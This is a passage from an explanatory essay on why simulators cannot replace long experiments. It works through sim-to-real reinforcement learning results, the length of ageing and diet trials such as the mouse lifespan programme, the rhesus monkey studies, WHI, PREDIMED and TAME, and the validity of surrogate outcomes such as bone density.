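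Further training on the real system can correct an overrated policy, though not always smoothly. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a "downward spiral" in which training reinforces overrated actions. These actions take the robot into states that the simulator covered poorly, where the value estimates are even less reliable.

### Two worlds with the same 12-week data

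Better modelling can reduce all of these errors if the data show which model is better, but sometimes they can't. For example, a new drug could have identical effects in two possible worlds on everything that anyone measures in the first 12 weeks. In world A, 30% of treated patients die within 20 years. In world B, 40% do, because the drug also does slow damage that no test detects until year five. A research team has only the 12-week records and fits a simulator to them.

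By Bayes' rule,

odds of world B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data in B ÷ probability of the data in A).

The last ratio is exactly 1, because both worlds produce the same records with the same probability. The odds therefore don't change, whether the team has a hundred patients or a hundred million. The simulator still needs an assumption about the years after week 12, and more rollouts only calculate the consequences of that assumption more precisely. If that assumption is world A, a billion rollouts will give a very precise estimate of 30%.

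Faster simulation doesn't help with this. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026) built a fast approximation of a call-centre simulator, which cut the computation needed to train a policy to about a quarter but added no information about actual callers.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, prove a formal version of the argument about actions that nobody has tried. In one of their examples, a shop sells out, so the retailer doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. If two possible worlds differ only in what happens after an untried action, they generate the same records until someone tries it. The probability that someone tries the action therefore limits how much any test can improve on guessing which world is the real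 one.

Frequent refitting to new records does not solve this. In one of Parikh and colleagues' constructed cases, the untried action gets steadily better while the records of the usual action stay the same. The operator's loss grows roughly with the square of the time since the untried action became the better one.

Researchers can get around this problem if they already know enough about the mechanism. Parikh and colleagues consider a population made up of several hidden types, where researchers know how each type responds to each action but not what proportion of the population each type makes up. Suppose that after 12 weeks a drug lowers some blood measurement by 10 points in type 1 patients and 2 points in type 2, and that 20-year mortality on the drug is 20% for type 1 and 40% for type 2. If the average fall is 6 points, half the patients belong to each type, and 20-year mortality would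 be 30%. But if both types had the same 12-week response, researchers could not infer the proportions from the average. The two mortality figures would also have to be known already, presumably from a study that lasted 20 years.

So the two-worlds argument shows that the link between week 12 and year 20 has to come from outside the 12-week data, for example from earlier long trials or from knowledge of how the drug acts. With such a link, long-term prediction may still be possible.

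### Simulating the body from physics

In principle, physics could supply that link. Everything in a body obeys known physical laws, so a large enough computer could simulate every atom from the first dose onward and show whether the damage in world B occurs. Molecular-dynamics programs already do this for small systems. They calculate the forces on every atom, move the atoms forward by a tiny time step and repeat. Each step is usually about 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds) because the fastest chemical bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds.

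Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> steps of 2 femtoseconds each. At a million steps per second, the simulation would take about 15 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. More processors can divide up the atoms within a step, but they can't run the steps at the same time, because each step needs the result of the one before. To keep pace with a living patient, the computer would have to finish every step in 2 femtoseconds. Light travels less than a thousandth of a millimetre in that time, so no signal could cross even one processor.

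The result would not be exact either, because these programs use approximate formulas for the forces. The simulation lemma guarantees an error under 5% over so many steps only if the transition error is below about 2 × 10<sup>−25</sup>. In practice many of the errors would cancel, but the lemma can't be used to estimate how many.

This calculation rules out only simulators that follow atoms. A coarser model may be enough if its variables capture whatever determines the outcome. Engineers don't simulate atoms to find out whether a bridge will stand, and a model of ageing that advances one year at a time needs only 30 steps to cover 30 years.

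Leaving out detail also creates problems, however. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) shows that when a simulator keeps only part of the real state, the current values of its variables may not be enough to predict what comes next, so correcting it requires their history as well. For example, two people may have the same blood pressure today, but one has had it for a month and the other for 20 years. We also can't derive the rules of a coarse model from physics. If one of its rules is that a certain kind of damage raises the yearly risk of death by a tenth, that number has to come from data.

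Researchers can check such a model with only about 170 treated patients, but they have to follow those patients for 20 years. That many patients is enough to distinguish a 20-year mortality of 30% from one of 40%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference and 5% risk of a false alarm. Records of untreated people, however detailed, test only how well the model predicts ageing without the drug.

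Researchers can check the model more quickly on old drugs, by giving it the first 12 weeks of completed trials and comparing its forecasts with the known results. Preferably, these would be trials not used to build the model. If it gets 20 out of 20 right, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 14% of similar drugs. This would be good evidence about another drug of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way, because the old trials may contain nothing like the damage in world B.

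### Chaos, hidden starting points and missing mechanisms

A simulator can also fail even when all its rules are right. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in the measured starting state grow until they dominate the forecast. If the errors double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days. Something similar may well limit how precisely anyone can predict when a particular person will develop cancer.

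But choosing a drug usually requires only averages over many patients, not that kind of prediction. These averages can be stable even when individual cases are unpredictable, just as July is reliably warmer than January in places where nobody can forecast next month's rain. Chaos is therefore less of an obstacle to policy learning than it might seem.

Not knowing the starting state is a separate problem. Two patients may have the same blood test results even though one has a small tumour. A scan might reveal the tumour today. If no scan is available, the modeller can run the simulator from many possible starting states and see how widely the outcomes vary.

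Neither remedy works when the simulator is missing a mechanism. If it omits the slow damage in world B, every run omits it, whatever the starting state. The simulated outcomes may then agree closely and all be wrong. The only direct way to find the mistake is to run an experiment long enough for the damage to appear.

### What an imperfect simulator can still do

Researchers may still be able to use a simulator to rule out bad policies when it cannot identify the best one. If the simulator's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most x, any policy that scores more than 2x below the top-scoring policy is truly worse than it. With a transition error of 0.001 and 100 steps, x is about 5% of the maximum value, so researchers could discard every policy that trails the top one by more than 10% of the maximum. With 1,000 steps, the gap would have to be about 74%, and very few policies would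 qualify. To apply this rule, researchers also need to know how large the simulator's errors can be.

Simulators can also help researchers choose experiments. The team with the 12-week data could simulate both worlds and look for the earliest measurement that would differ between them, but only if someone has thought of world B. If the damage in world B would appear in kidney tests at year five, the team can plan a five-year trial with kidney tests instead of a 20-year trial that counts deaths.

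Parikh and colleagues compare the simulator to a wind tunnel because an operator can use it to estimate the cost of an experiment before running it. Their procedure simulates the system with and without each candidate experiment, then accepts the most promising ones until their total estimated cost reaches a fixed budget. The real cost can exceed the budget, but only by an amount that depends on the simulator's errors. They tested this on a simulated fleet of vending machines after customer demand had changed. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few percent. Planned experiments did best in most scenarios where mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at many machines.

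Hemo and colleagues use the simulator only to reduce noise. In the simplest form of their method, the learner takes a real result, subtracts the simulator's prediction for the same case, and adds back the simulator's average prediction. If the simulator is always 5 points too high, the error cancels. If predictions and real results have a correlation of 0.9, the best version of this correction cuts the variance to 19% of its original value, so about a fifth as many real outcomes give the same precision. In a drug trial, that would mean fewer patients, but each would still need the full follow-up. The method also can't remove the randomness in how the real system responds to a given action in a given state.

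In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical argument that learning to explore requires a less precise simulator than learning to solve a task. A policy trained on a poor simulator may fail to push an object to the right place but still touch it often enough to produce useful data.

The proof uses a version of the combination lock. Two possible real worlds are equally close to the simulator and differ only near the end, in a state that the learner reaches by choosing the same action every time. The simulator's best policy always chooses the other action. A learner that starts from this policy and adds random variations needs about 2<sup>H</sup> rollouts to find out which world it is in, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million rollouts. But the simulator is accurate up to the state where the worlds differ, so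 a policy trained in it to visit every state reaches that state directly.

For a broader class of problems, they prove that the number of rollouts needed to explore this way grows only as a power of the horizon, provided the simulator is accurate enough. The guarantee has little practical use. With 10 features, 10 steps and 2 actions, the transition error must be below about two in a million even in the most favourable case. Getting within a tenth of the maximum reward would then take on the order of 10<sup>18</sup> rollouts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

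Wagenmaker and colleagues' robot did much better than that. The task was to push a puck to the edge of a table, and policies trained in simulation failed at it on the real robot. They trained 15 exploratory policies in the simulator and used them to collect real data, from which the robot learned the task in all six runs. Training the simulator's best policy further on the real robot failed in all six runs.

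In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) instead transfer the simulator's estimates of how promising each state is. For example, a hammer near the nail is better than one far away. The real robot then has to learn only short sequences of movements that lead to more promising states. On five tasks where direct transfer failed, including hammering and inserting parts, this method needed up to ten times fewer real samples than standard methods. A medical version would need a simulator that correctly ranks patients' conditions by their long-term prospects, even if it gets the short-term details wrong, but for a new drug the 12-week data don't establish that ranking.

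Wagenmaker and colleagues' algorithm also needs very few serial rounds, which would matter much more in a drug trial than for a robot. It computes all the exploratory policies in the simulator beforehand, so a learner can run them on the real system in one large batch. A second batch compares the policy learned from the first with the policy from the simulator. If each round took three years, the two would take six, compared with the 60 years that Huang and colleagues' lower bound implied for 100 decisions without a simulator. The comparison is rough because the two results make different assumptions. The algorithm's guarantee requires a simulator accurate at every step of the horizon, and for a new drug, nobody can confirm that without waiting for some of the long-term outcomes.

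## What ageing and diet trials show about the time an outcome takes

Researchers need long-term outcomes to check a simulator of ageing, and these come from a few long studies. Studies in mice take three or four years, and studies in monkeys take decades. In people, the length of a trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and how long the treatment takes to work.

### Sixty-six drugs in mice

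The Interventions Testing Program runs each of its mouse studies in Maine, Michigan and Texas at the same time. The mice are genetically full siblings but no two are identical, so a result should not depend on one inbred strain. According to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026), each study has an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one of the three laboratories produces no data that year. They put the cost of a mouse lifespan study at $100,000 to $300,000.

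The strongest single drug so far is rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent transplant rejection. In *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice*, Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2009) started treatment at 600 days of age, roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. When they analysed the results, only 38 of 1,901 mice were still alive. Rapamycin raised mean lifespan by 9% in males and 13% in females, and life expectancy measured from the first dose by 28% and 38%. The age by which 90% of the mice had died, a measure of maximum lifespan, rose by 9% and 14%.

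Starting treatment late also shortens the wait. Ninety percent of the treated females had died within 645 days of the first dose. If treatment starts at seven months, as it often does in this programme, the wait from the first dose to the same age is more than a year longer. Austad and colleagues note that most drugs that lengthen life in mice still work when treatment begins at 16 to 20 months. A laboratory that keeps a supply of old mice could therefore shorten each round by about a year, but it might miss drugs that work only when given early.

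The first rapamycin result raised questions that each needed another lifespan study. *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* reports that starting the drug at nine months of age gave a similar benefit to starting at twenty, that higher doses worked better within the range tested, and that adding metformin, a diabetes drug, gave no significant improvement over rapamycin alone. The programme overlaps its studies, so the mice that started at nine months belonged to a cohort only one year behind the first.

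*Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (Strong, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports on six new drugs given to mice of the 2021 cohort, so this round took about four years. The three drugs in the title raised the median lifespan of males by 5% to 9%, and none of the six extended the lifespan of females. Of 60 agents tested earlier, 14 had lengthened life in at least one sex. In total, 17 of 66 agents succeeded in 21 years, or about eight of every 31 tested per decade.

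Expert judgement has not been a good substitute for these experiments. Austad and colleagues report that only about 15% of the agents approved for testing lengthen life at the first dose tried. Some results were also unexpected. Canagliflozin, the diabetes drug that lengthened life in males, shortened it in females when treatment started at 16 months. This may be because old females had about three times as much of the drug in their blood as old males.

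A similar programme uses the worm *C. elegans*, which ages about 50 times faster than a mouse. According to the *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* report, the programme tested 77 compounds in 891 trials between 2013 and 2024. This is about 64 compounds per decade, only twice the rate in mice. Because worms live for only a few weeks, most of the time goes to other work, including choosing compounds and repeating the tests in several strains and laboratories. The programme spent nearly two years making its results reproducible. Worms allow many more successive rounds of testing, but Austad and colleagues say there are too few data to estimate how often a drug that works in worms will also work in mice.

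### Rare events and slow effects

Human trials can't wait for nearly everyone to die. Instead, investigators compare how quickly deaths, fractures or heart attacks occur in two groups. The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet had the event have it, and the hazard ratio (HR) is the hazard in the treated group divided by the hazard in the control group. An HR of 0.8 means that treatment lowers the rate by a fifth. For two groups of equal size, the number of events a trial needs is

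events = 4(z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)² / (ln HR)².

The value of z<sub>1</sub> depends on the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5%. The value of z<sub>2</sub> depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and is 1.28 for 90%. The natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, so a trial of a treatment with an HR of 0.8 needs about 844 events.

The number of participants does not appear in the formula and matters only because larger trials accumulate events faster. If 2% of participants have an event each year, a trial of 10,000 people reaches 844 events in about four years, and a trial of 20,000 does so in about two. The size of the effect matters even more. Detecting an HR of 0.9 requires almost 3,800 events, compared with fewer than 90 for an HR of 0.5.

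This assumes that the treatment works from the first day. Suppose instead that it has no effect for four years and then lowers the hazard by a fifth. Events in the first four years dilute the later benefit, because the relevant value of ln HR is its average over all events. After eight years, this average is half of −0.223, so the trial needs four times as many events. The table shows how long each kind of trial takes at 2% a year, ignoring the gradual fall in the number of people who have not yet had an event.

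| Participants | Wait if the treatment works at once | Wait if it starts working after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2 years | 10.7 years |
| 20,000 | 2.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 5.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2 weeks | 4.4 years |

If the investigators knew about the lag in advance, they could count only events after year four, and a trial of 20,000 people would then take about six years. But adding more people could not shorten the wait to less than four years. A treatment for ageing could easily have a lag like this if it works by slowing the build-up of damage.

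Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is closer to the first case, because fractures are rare and unpredictable even in people at high risk. Teslo's essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the large final trials of osteoporosis drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years. They cost between $500 million and $1 billion, or very roughly $50,000 to $60,000 per participant. A company could shorten the wait by enrolling more people, but few would want to at that price.

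Only two candidates remain in late-stage development, though the drugs themselves are not the main problem. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they predict the human response so well that 83.7% of these final trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. A good animal model makes a trial more likely to succeed, but the trial still has to run until enough fractures occur. Teslo also cites an estimate from cancer research that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If so, long waits also mean that companies try fewer treatments in parallel.

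### Two answers from monkeys

Calorie restriction, which means eating less without becoming malnourished, lengthens life in many strains of mice and rats. Separate teams at the US National Institute on Aging and the University of Wisconsin began testing it in rhesus monkeys in the late 1980s. Captive rhesus monkeys live about 26 years on average and can reach 40.

The Wisconsin team found a clear benefit and the institute's team found none. *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017) is the two teams' joint analysis of records up to July 2015. At Wisconsin, control monkeys died at 1.87 times the rate of restricted ones (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 3.11). At the institute, survival did not differ significantly, and among animals that began restriction young, the restricted group reached 80% mortality before the controls did.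 About 38% of the institute's younger cohort was still alive, so this part of the result was incomplete even after 28 years.

| | National Institute on Aging | University of Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1987 | 1989 |
| Monkeys | 121 | 76 |
| Age when restriction began | 1 to 23 years | 7 to 15 years |
| Food for controls | Measured portions | Close to as much as they wanted |
| Sugar (sucrose) as a share of carbohydrate | Under 7% | 45% |
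| Origin of the monkeys | India and China | India |

The most important difference seems to be in the controls. Wisconsin's controls were about 18% heavier than the average for captive rhesus monkeys, while most of the institute's controls weighed about that average or less. The Wisconsin study therefore compared restriction with something like overeating, while the institute's study compared it with a fairly moderate diet. Monkeys that joined the institute's study when old lived unusually long whether restricted or not, and ate about as little as Wisconsin's restricted animals. This suggests that eating less than the Wisconsin controls did is beneficial, but that cutting food further brings no added benefit.

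Chance may also have contributed. If restriction had the effect that the Wisconsin team estimated, a study would need about 81 deaths for 80% power under the formula above, and Wisconsin had only 76 monkeys. Mattison and colleagues acknowledge that neither study had longevity as a primary outcome. Endometriosis, a growth of womb tissue outside the womb, also complicated the comparison. Its complications killed 12 of the 44 females in the institute's younger cohort, compared with 2 of 30 females at Wisconsin.

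The studies' results were closer on health than on survival. Control animals developed age-related conditions at 2.7 times the rate of restricted animals at Wisconsin, and at twice the rate in the institute's younger cohort. To test directly which design difference explains why the survival results differed, researchers would have to vary the differences one at a time and wait another two or three decades.

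Testing is faster in dogs, which are large animals that share our homes. Austad and colleagues describe an ongoing trial of rapamycin in pet dogs, designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan.

### Why diet is harder than drugs

Keepers controlled what the monkeys ate, but participants in CALERIE, a two-year trial of calorie restriction in people, could not keep to the degree of restriction used in laboratory animals. Imperfect adherence weakens the measured effect, and the number of events a trial needs rises with the inverse square of that effect. If a diet lowers the hazard by a fifth but only half the treated group follows it, the measured hazard ratio is about 0.9, and the trial needs almost 3,800 events instead of 844.

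Between 1993 and 1998, the Women's Health Initiative enrolled 48,835 American women aged 50 to 79 in a trial of a low-fat diet. It assigned 40% of them to a programme that aimed to reduce fat to 20% of calories, with more fruit, vegetables and grains, and the rest to their usual diet. *Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer* (Prentice, Caan and colleagues, 2006) reported that the groups' fat intake differed by 10.7% of calories in the first year and by 8.1% in the sixth.

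After an average of 8.1 years, 1,727 women had developed breast cancer. The hazard ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.01, so the trial neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. A trial needs about 4,700 cases, almost three times as many, to detect a hazard ratio of 0.91 with 90% power. The investigators also found no significant effect on heart disease, stroke or colorectal cancer.

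In the women's later records, Chlebowski, Aragaki and colleagues (2020, *Dietary Modification and Breast Cancer Mortality*) found that after a median of 19.6 years, deaths from breast cancer were 21% less frequent in the low-fat group. This is far from conclusive, because it rests on 383 deaths and is one of many outcomes that researchers have examined in the trial. If the effect is real, it took about twenty years to become visible, most of them after the diet programme had ended.

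PREDIMED, a Spanish trial, seemed to give a faster and clearer answer. From 2003 to 2009, investigators enrolled 7,447 people aged 55 to 80 at high risk of heart disease. Two groups received advice on a Mediterranean diet. One of them also got free olive oil and the other free nuts, which presumably helped adherence. A control group received advice to eat less fat. The trial ended early because the Mediterranean groups were doing better. *Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease with a Mediterranean Diet* (2013), by Estruch, Ros and colleagues, reported about 30% fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease in each Mediterranean group than in the control group after a median of 4.8 years.

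The PREDIMED team retracted its paper in 2018 because some participants had not been randomly assigned. Some had joined the same group as another member of their household, and one investigator had assigned entire clinics to a single diet. The team republished the trial that year with a new analysis, and the estimates barely changed, even without the 1,588 people whose assignment departed, or may have departed, from the protocol. Only 288 participants had an event, and each Mediterranean group's comparison with the controls used about 200 of these. With so few events, a trial that ends early because the results look good tends to exaggerate the benefit. Repeating PREDIMED with proper randomization would take most of another decade.

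Random assignment matters because records of what people choose to eat are easy to misread. Austad and colleagues note that people who restrict their calories severely for years are much healthier than sedentary, overweight people, but show few obvious benefits compared with people who are equally lean for other reasons. The first comparison mixes the effect of eating little with the effects of being lean and active. This is called confounding, and more records of the same kind do not remove it.

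Investigators also cannot hide a diet from the people eating it, whereas they can disguise a drug by giving the control group an identical dummy pill. Participants who know their group may change other habits too, and those in the control group may adopt the diet on their own. The groups can also receive different amounts of support. For the first three years of PREDIMED, the control group got little more than an annual leaflet after its initial training, while the Mediterranean groups had regular sessions. The investigators changed this in 2006. A committee that did not know who was in which group confirmed the heart attacks and strokes, which helped prevent bias in counting them but did not remove the differences in how the groups were treated.

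Even people who follow a diet perfectly change more than one thing. Someone who eats less fat usually eats more of something else, and a trial measures the combined effect of both changes. Separating the effects requires more groups or more trials.

### Time lost to recruitment, approval and funding

In the table, each comparison of a treatment with a control group is one answer, timed from the start of the study to the publication of its main results. The answers are not fully independent, because drugs tested in the same mouse cohort share controls, as do the two Mediterranean diets.

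| Study | Period | Answers | Answers per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions Testing Program | 2004–2025 | 66 | about 31 |
| Two monkey studies | 1987–2017 | 2, to the same question | 0.7 |
| Women's Health Initiative diet trial | 1993–2006 | 1 | 0.8 |
| PREDIMED | 2003–2013 | 2 | 2 |

Part of each trial's length came from recruiting participants rather than waiting for biological effects. PREDIMED took almost six years to recruit its participants, longer than it followed the typical participant. If all of them had joined on the first day, the investigators could have collected the same amount of follow-up in under five years instead of about seven. The Women's Health Initiative took five years to recruit. More clinics, more staff and software that matches patients to trials can shorten recruitment.

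Approval takes time too. In the United States, a first trial in humans typically needs clearance from both an ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. Teslo reports that trial sites there can begin treating patients about twice as fast, though the evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. Adopting Australia's system in the United States would speed up the small early trials in which researchers learn how a drug behaves, but trials that measure fractures or heart attacks would still have to wait for them to occur.

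Funding has caused the worst delay in this field. Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) would give metformin or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 centres and follow them for six years. Researchers took the idea to the FDA in 2015, and one of them told Michigan Public (2024) that the agency was receptive. The researchers and the FDA agreed on a composite outcome that counts the first of several common diseases of old age, which makes events much more frequent than if only deaths counted. To reach 844 events among 3,000 people in six years, about 5.4% of those still free of an event must have one each year. If 2% died each year, there would be only about 340 deaths.

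*The TAME Metformin Study One Pager* (2016) put the trial's cost at $64 million, about an eighth of the low end of Teslo's range for osteoporosis trials. In September 2026, Austad and colleagues estimated about $50 million and reported that the cost had so far prevented the trial from starting. The American Federation for Aging Research is still seeking donors on its page *The TAME Trial*. Metformin is off patent and costs little more than aspirin, so no company stands to earn much from a positive result. Eleven years have passed since the approach to the FDA, almost twice the trial's planned length. Even if treatment began in January 2027, there would be no results before 2033.

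In the meantime, the case for metformin has weakened. The mouse programme could not replicate earlier reports that metformin lengthens life, and Austad and colleagues suggest that researchers choosing a drug today might prefer canagliflozin or a related drug.

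## Early measurements used in place of final outcomes

The metformin trial would take six years because its investigators have to wait for enough participants to fall ill. If a blood test after six months reliably showed how much illness a drug would prevent, the trial could end within about a year and cost much less. An early measurement used in place of the final outcome is called a surrogate outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, often check whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Many measurements predict who will live longer, but it is much harder to show that people live longer because a drug improved the measurement.

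### When a surrogate is valid

The standard definition comes from the statistician Ross Prentice, who later led the breast cancer report from the low-fat diet trial. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, Prentice proposed in 1989 that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the final outcome. The main condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing whether the patient took the drug should not improve their prediction:

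P(final outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(final outcome | surrogate).

The surrogate must also predict the final outcome, and a treatment that shifts the surrogate must shift the average risk of the outcome too.

A surrogate's correlation with survival shows that it predicts survival, but not that a treatment that improves the surrogate will save lives. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people have a low level of some blood marker and 500 have a high level. Without treatment, 10% of the first group and 30% of the second would die within ten years, a total of 200 deaths. A drug given to everyone lowers the marker to the low level in 400 of the 500 people with high levels. If the marker captures the drug's whole effect on survival, deaths fall to 120. But if the drug also damages the heart and adds 10 percentage points to everyone's risk, deaths rise to 220. If the marker is only a sign of a hidden disease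 that the drug doesn't affect, deaths stay at 200.

| Case | Deaths among people with a low marker | Deaths among people with a high marker | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 200 |
| Drug, marker captures the whole effect | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 |
| Drug also damages the heart | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 220 |
| Marker is only a sign of disease | 170 of 900 (19%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 200 |

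In every row, people with a low marker die less often than people with a high one. A trial that measured only the marker would find the same large improvement in all three drug cases, although the drug saves 80 lives in one, kills 20 people in another and has no effect on deaths in the last. Prentice's condition fails in the two cases where the drug doesn't save lives, because people with a low marker have a higher risk of death if they take the drug than if they don't.

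The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the final outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a surrogate can fail Prentice's condition even if the treatment affects the final outcome only through that surrogate. This happens when something unmeasured, such as general frailty, influences both the surrogate and the final outcome.

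To check the condition directly, researchers need the final outcomes of people who took the treatment, which they had hoped to avoid waiting for. They also have to show that no part of the effect bypasses the surrogate, but a trial can only show that this part is probably small. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for trial reports, therefore describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

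### Combining several early measurements

One early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, but several together may come closer. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a prediction of the final outcome. Researchers first use older records that contain both the early measurements and the final outcome to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measurements. They then run a new experiment, apply the formula to each participant's early measurements, and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

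Suppose a school programme raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The programme's estimated effect on the graduation rate is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points, and this estimate is available years before any of the pupils graduate.

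The method rests on three assumptions. First, no unmeasured factor may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare; random assignment ensures this. Second, the early measurements, together with background facts such as age, must satisfy Prentice's condition. Third, people with the same early measurements and background must have the same chances of each final outcome in the older records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call this third assumption comparability. They prove that the two sets of data alone cannot show whether the assumptions hold.

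Their example of a failure is a clickbait advertisement. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. Clickbait gets many more clicks without making anyone want the product, so a formula fitted to those records to predict sales from clicks would predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the website would reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

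Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment that had followed people in four parts of California for nine years. They hid the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and predicted them using records from the other three. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, they came close to the true nine-year effect on employment. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the actual outcomes, a reduction that would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many participants. It was smaller because the prediction leaves out much of the luck that affects whether someone has a job in a given year.

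The prediction required a year and a half of data from Riverside and nine years of records from the other locations, where people had gone through the same kind of programme. A new kind of treatment has no such records. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers can reuse them.

Online companies can check a surrogate index on a large scale because their "long-term" outcomes take only months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared index predictions with two-month results at Netflix. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time, but agreement was easier to reach because about 79% of the two-month results were not significant. Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% had a significant benefit after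 two months. The index missed 35% of the changes that had such a benefit. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the two-month results, which are also noisy. This is a good record for choosing website features, where a wrong choice does little harm and the company can reverse it.

### A failure in heart patients and a success in bone

The best-known failure in medicine came from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The CAST investigators first gave each patient a drug, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats it suppressed to receive either a drug or a placebo. In 1991 they reported that 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died after an average of ten months,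 compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, in every patient assigned to them, but more than doubled the death rate. They could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, so part of their effect bypassed the surrogate, as in the third row of the table.

CAST gave a quick answer because the harm was so large. About 55 deaths are enough to detect a death rate 2.4 times as high, by the formula for trial size. Detecting a 10% increase would have required about 4,600 deaths, and the drugs might have stayed in use for years.

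Bone mineral density, which doctors measure with a low-dose X-ray scan, has a better record, although it once failed for fluoride, which made patients' bones denser but did not prevent fractures in a trial. *Proxy Praxis*, a series on surrogate outcomes from the US think tank IFP, explains that fluoride changes the mineral itself and makes bone more brittle. Almost all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone, and for these drugs greater density is associated with fewer fractures.

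A group of academics set out in 2013 to establish formally whether bone density could serve as a surrogate for fractures. They pooled records of more than 150,000 people from about 50 randomised trials and compared how much each treatment raised density with how much it reduced fractures. For both spinal and other fractures, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65, meaning that differences in density gains accounted for about two-thirds of the differences between trials in fracture prevention. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between patients, because each treatment counts as a test of whether changing the surrogate changes the outcome.

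The FDA qualified the measure on 19 December 2025, twelve years after the project began. It took that long even though no new trial was necessary and doctors had used density scans since the 1980s. The first five years went mainly to finding the data, negotiating with the companies that owned it and analysing it, and the next seven went to the regulatory process. The project had only about $2 million, and IFP argues that more money for staff would have saved time. IFP also expects that new markers could take several decades, because researchers would first have to run the trials.

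The FDA (2025) qualified only the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, and only for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. IFP estimates that trials could shrink from at least 10,000 participants to between 500 and 1,000, and cost less than $100 million. It also expects them to take under 18 months, but that looks too optimistic for trials using the 24-month measure. With a year of turnaround, two-year trials allow three complete rounds in a decade, while fracture trials of three to five years allow one or two.

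Smaller trials also miss more side effects. Merck abandoned the osteoporosis drug odanacatib after a programme with more than 16,000 women because the drug raised the risk of stroke, even though it prevented fractures. If a drug causes one extra stroke in every 200 patients, a trial that treats 8,000 people will have about 40 extra strokes, and one that treats 500 will have two or three, too few to notice. Hip density is a surrogate for fractures, but it doesn't measure a drug's other effects.

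Quicker trials would probably also attract more investment. According to the cancer research that Teslo cites, about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on early measurements, compared with only about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment.

### Ageing clocks and two years of eating less

For ageing, the leading candidates are ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate biological age from molecular measurements. Many use DNA methylation, small chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. Others use proteins. Xiao, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies*, consider proteins especially promising because doctors already use them to judge patients' prospects and drugs often act on them.

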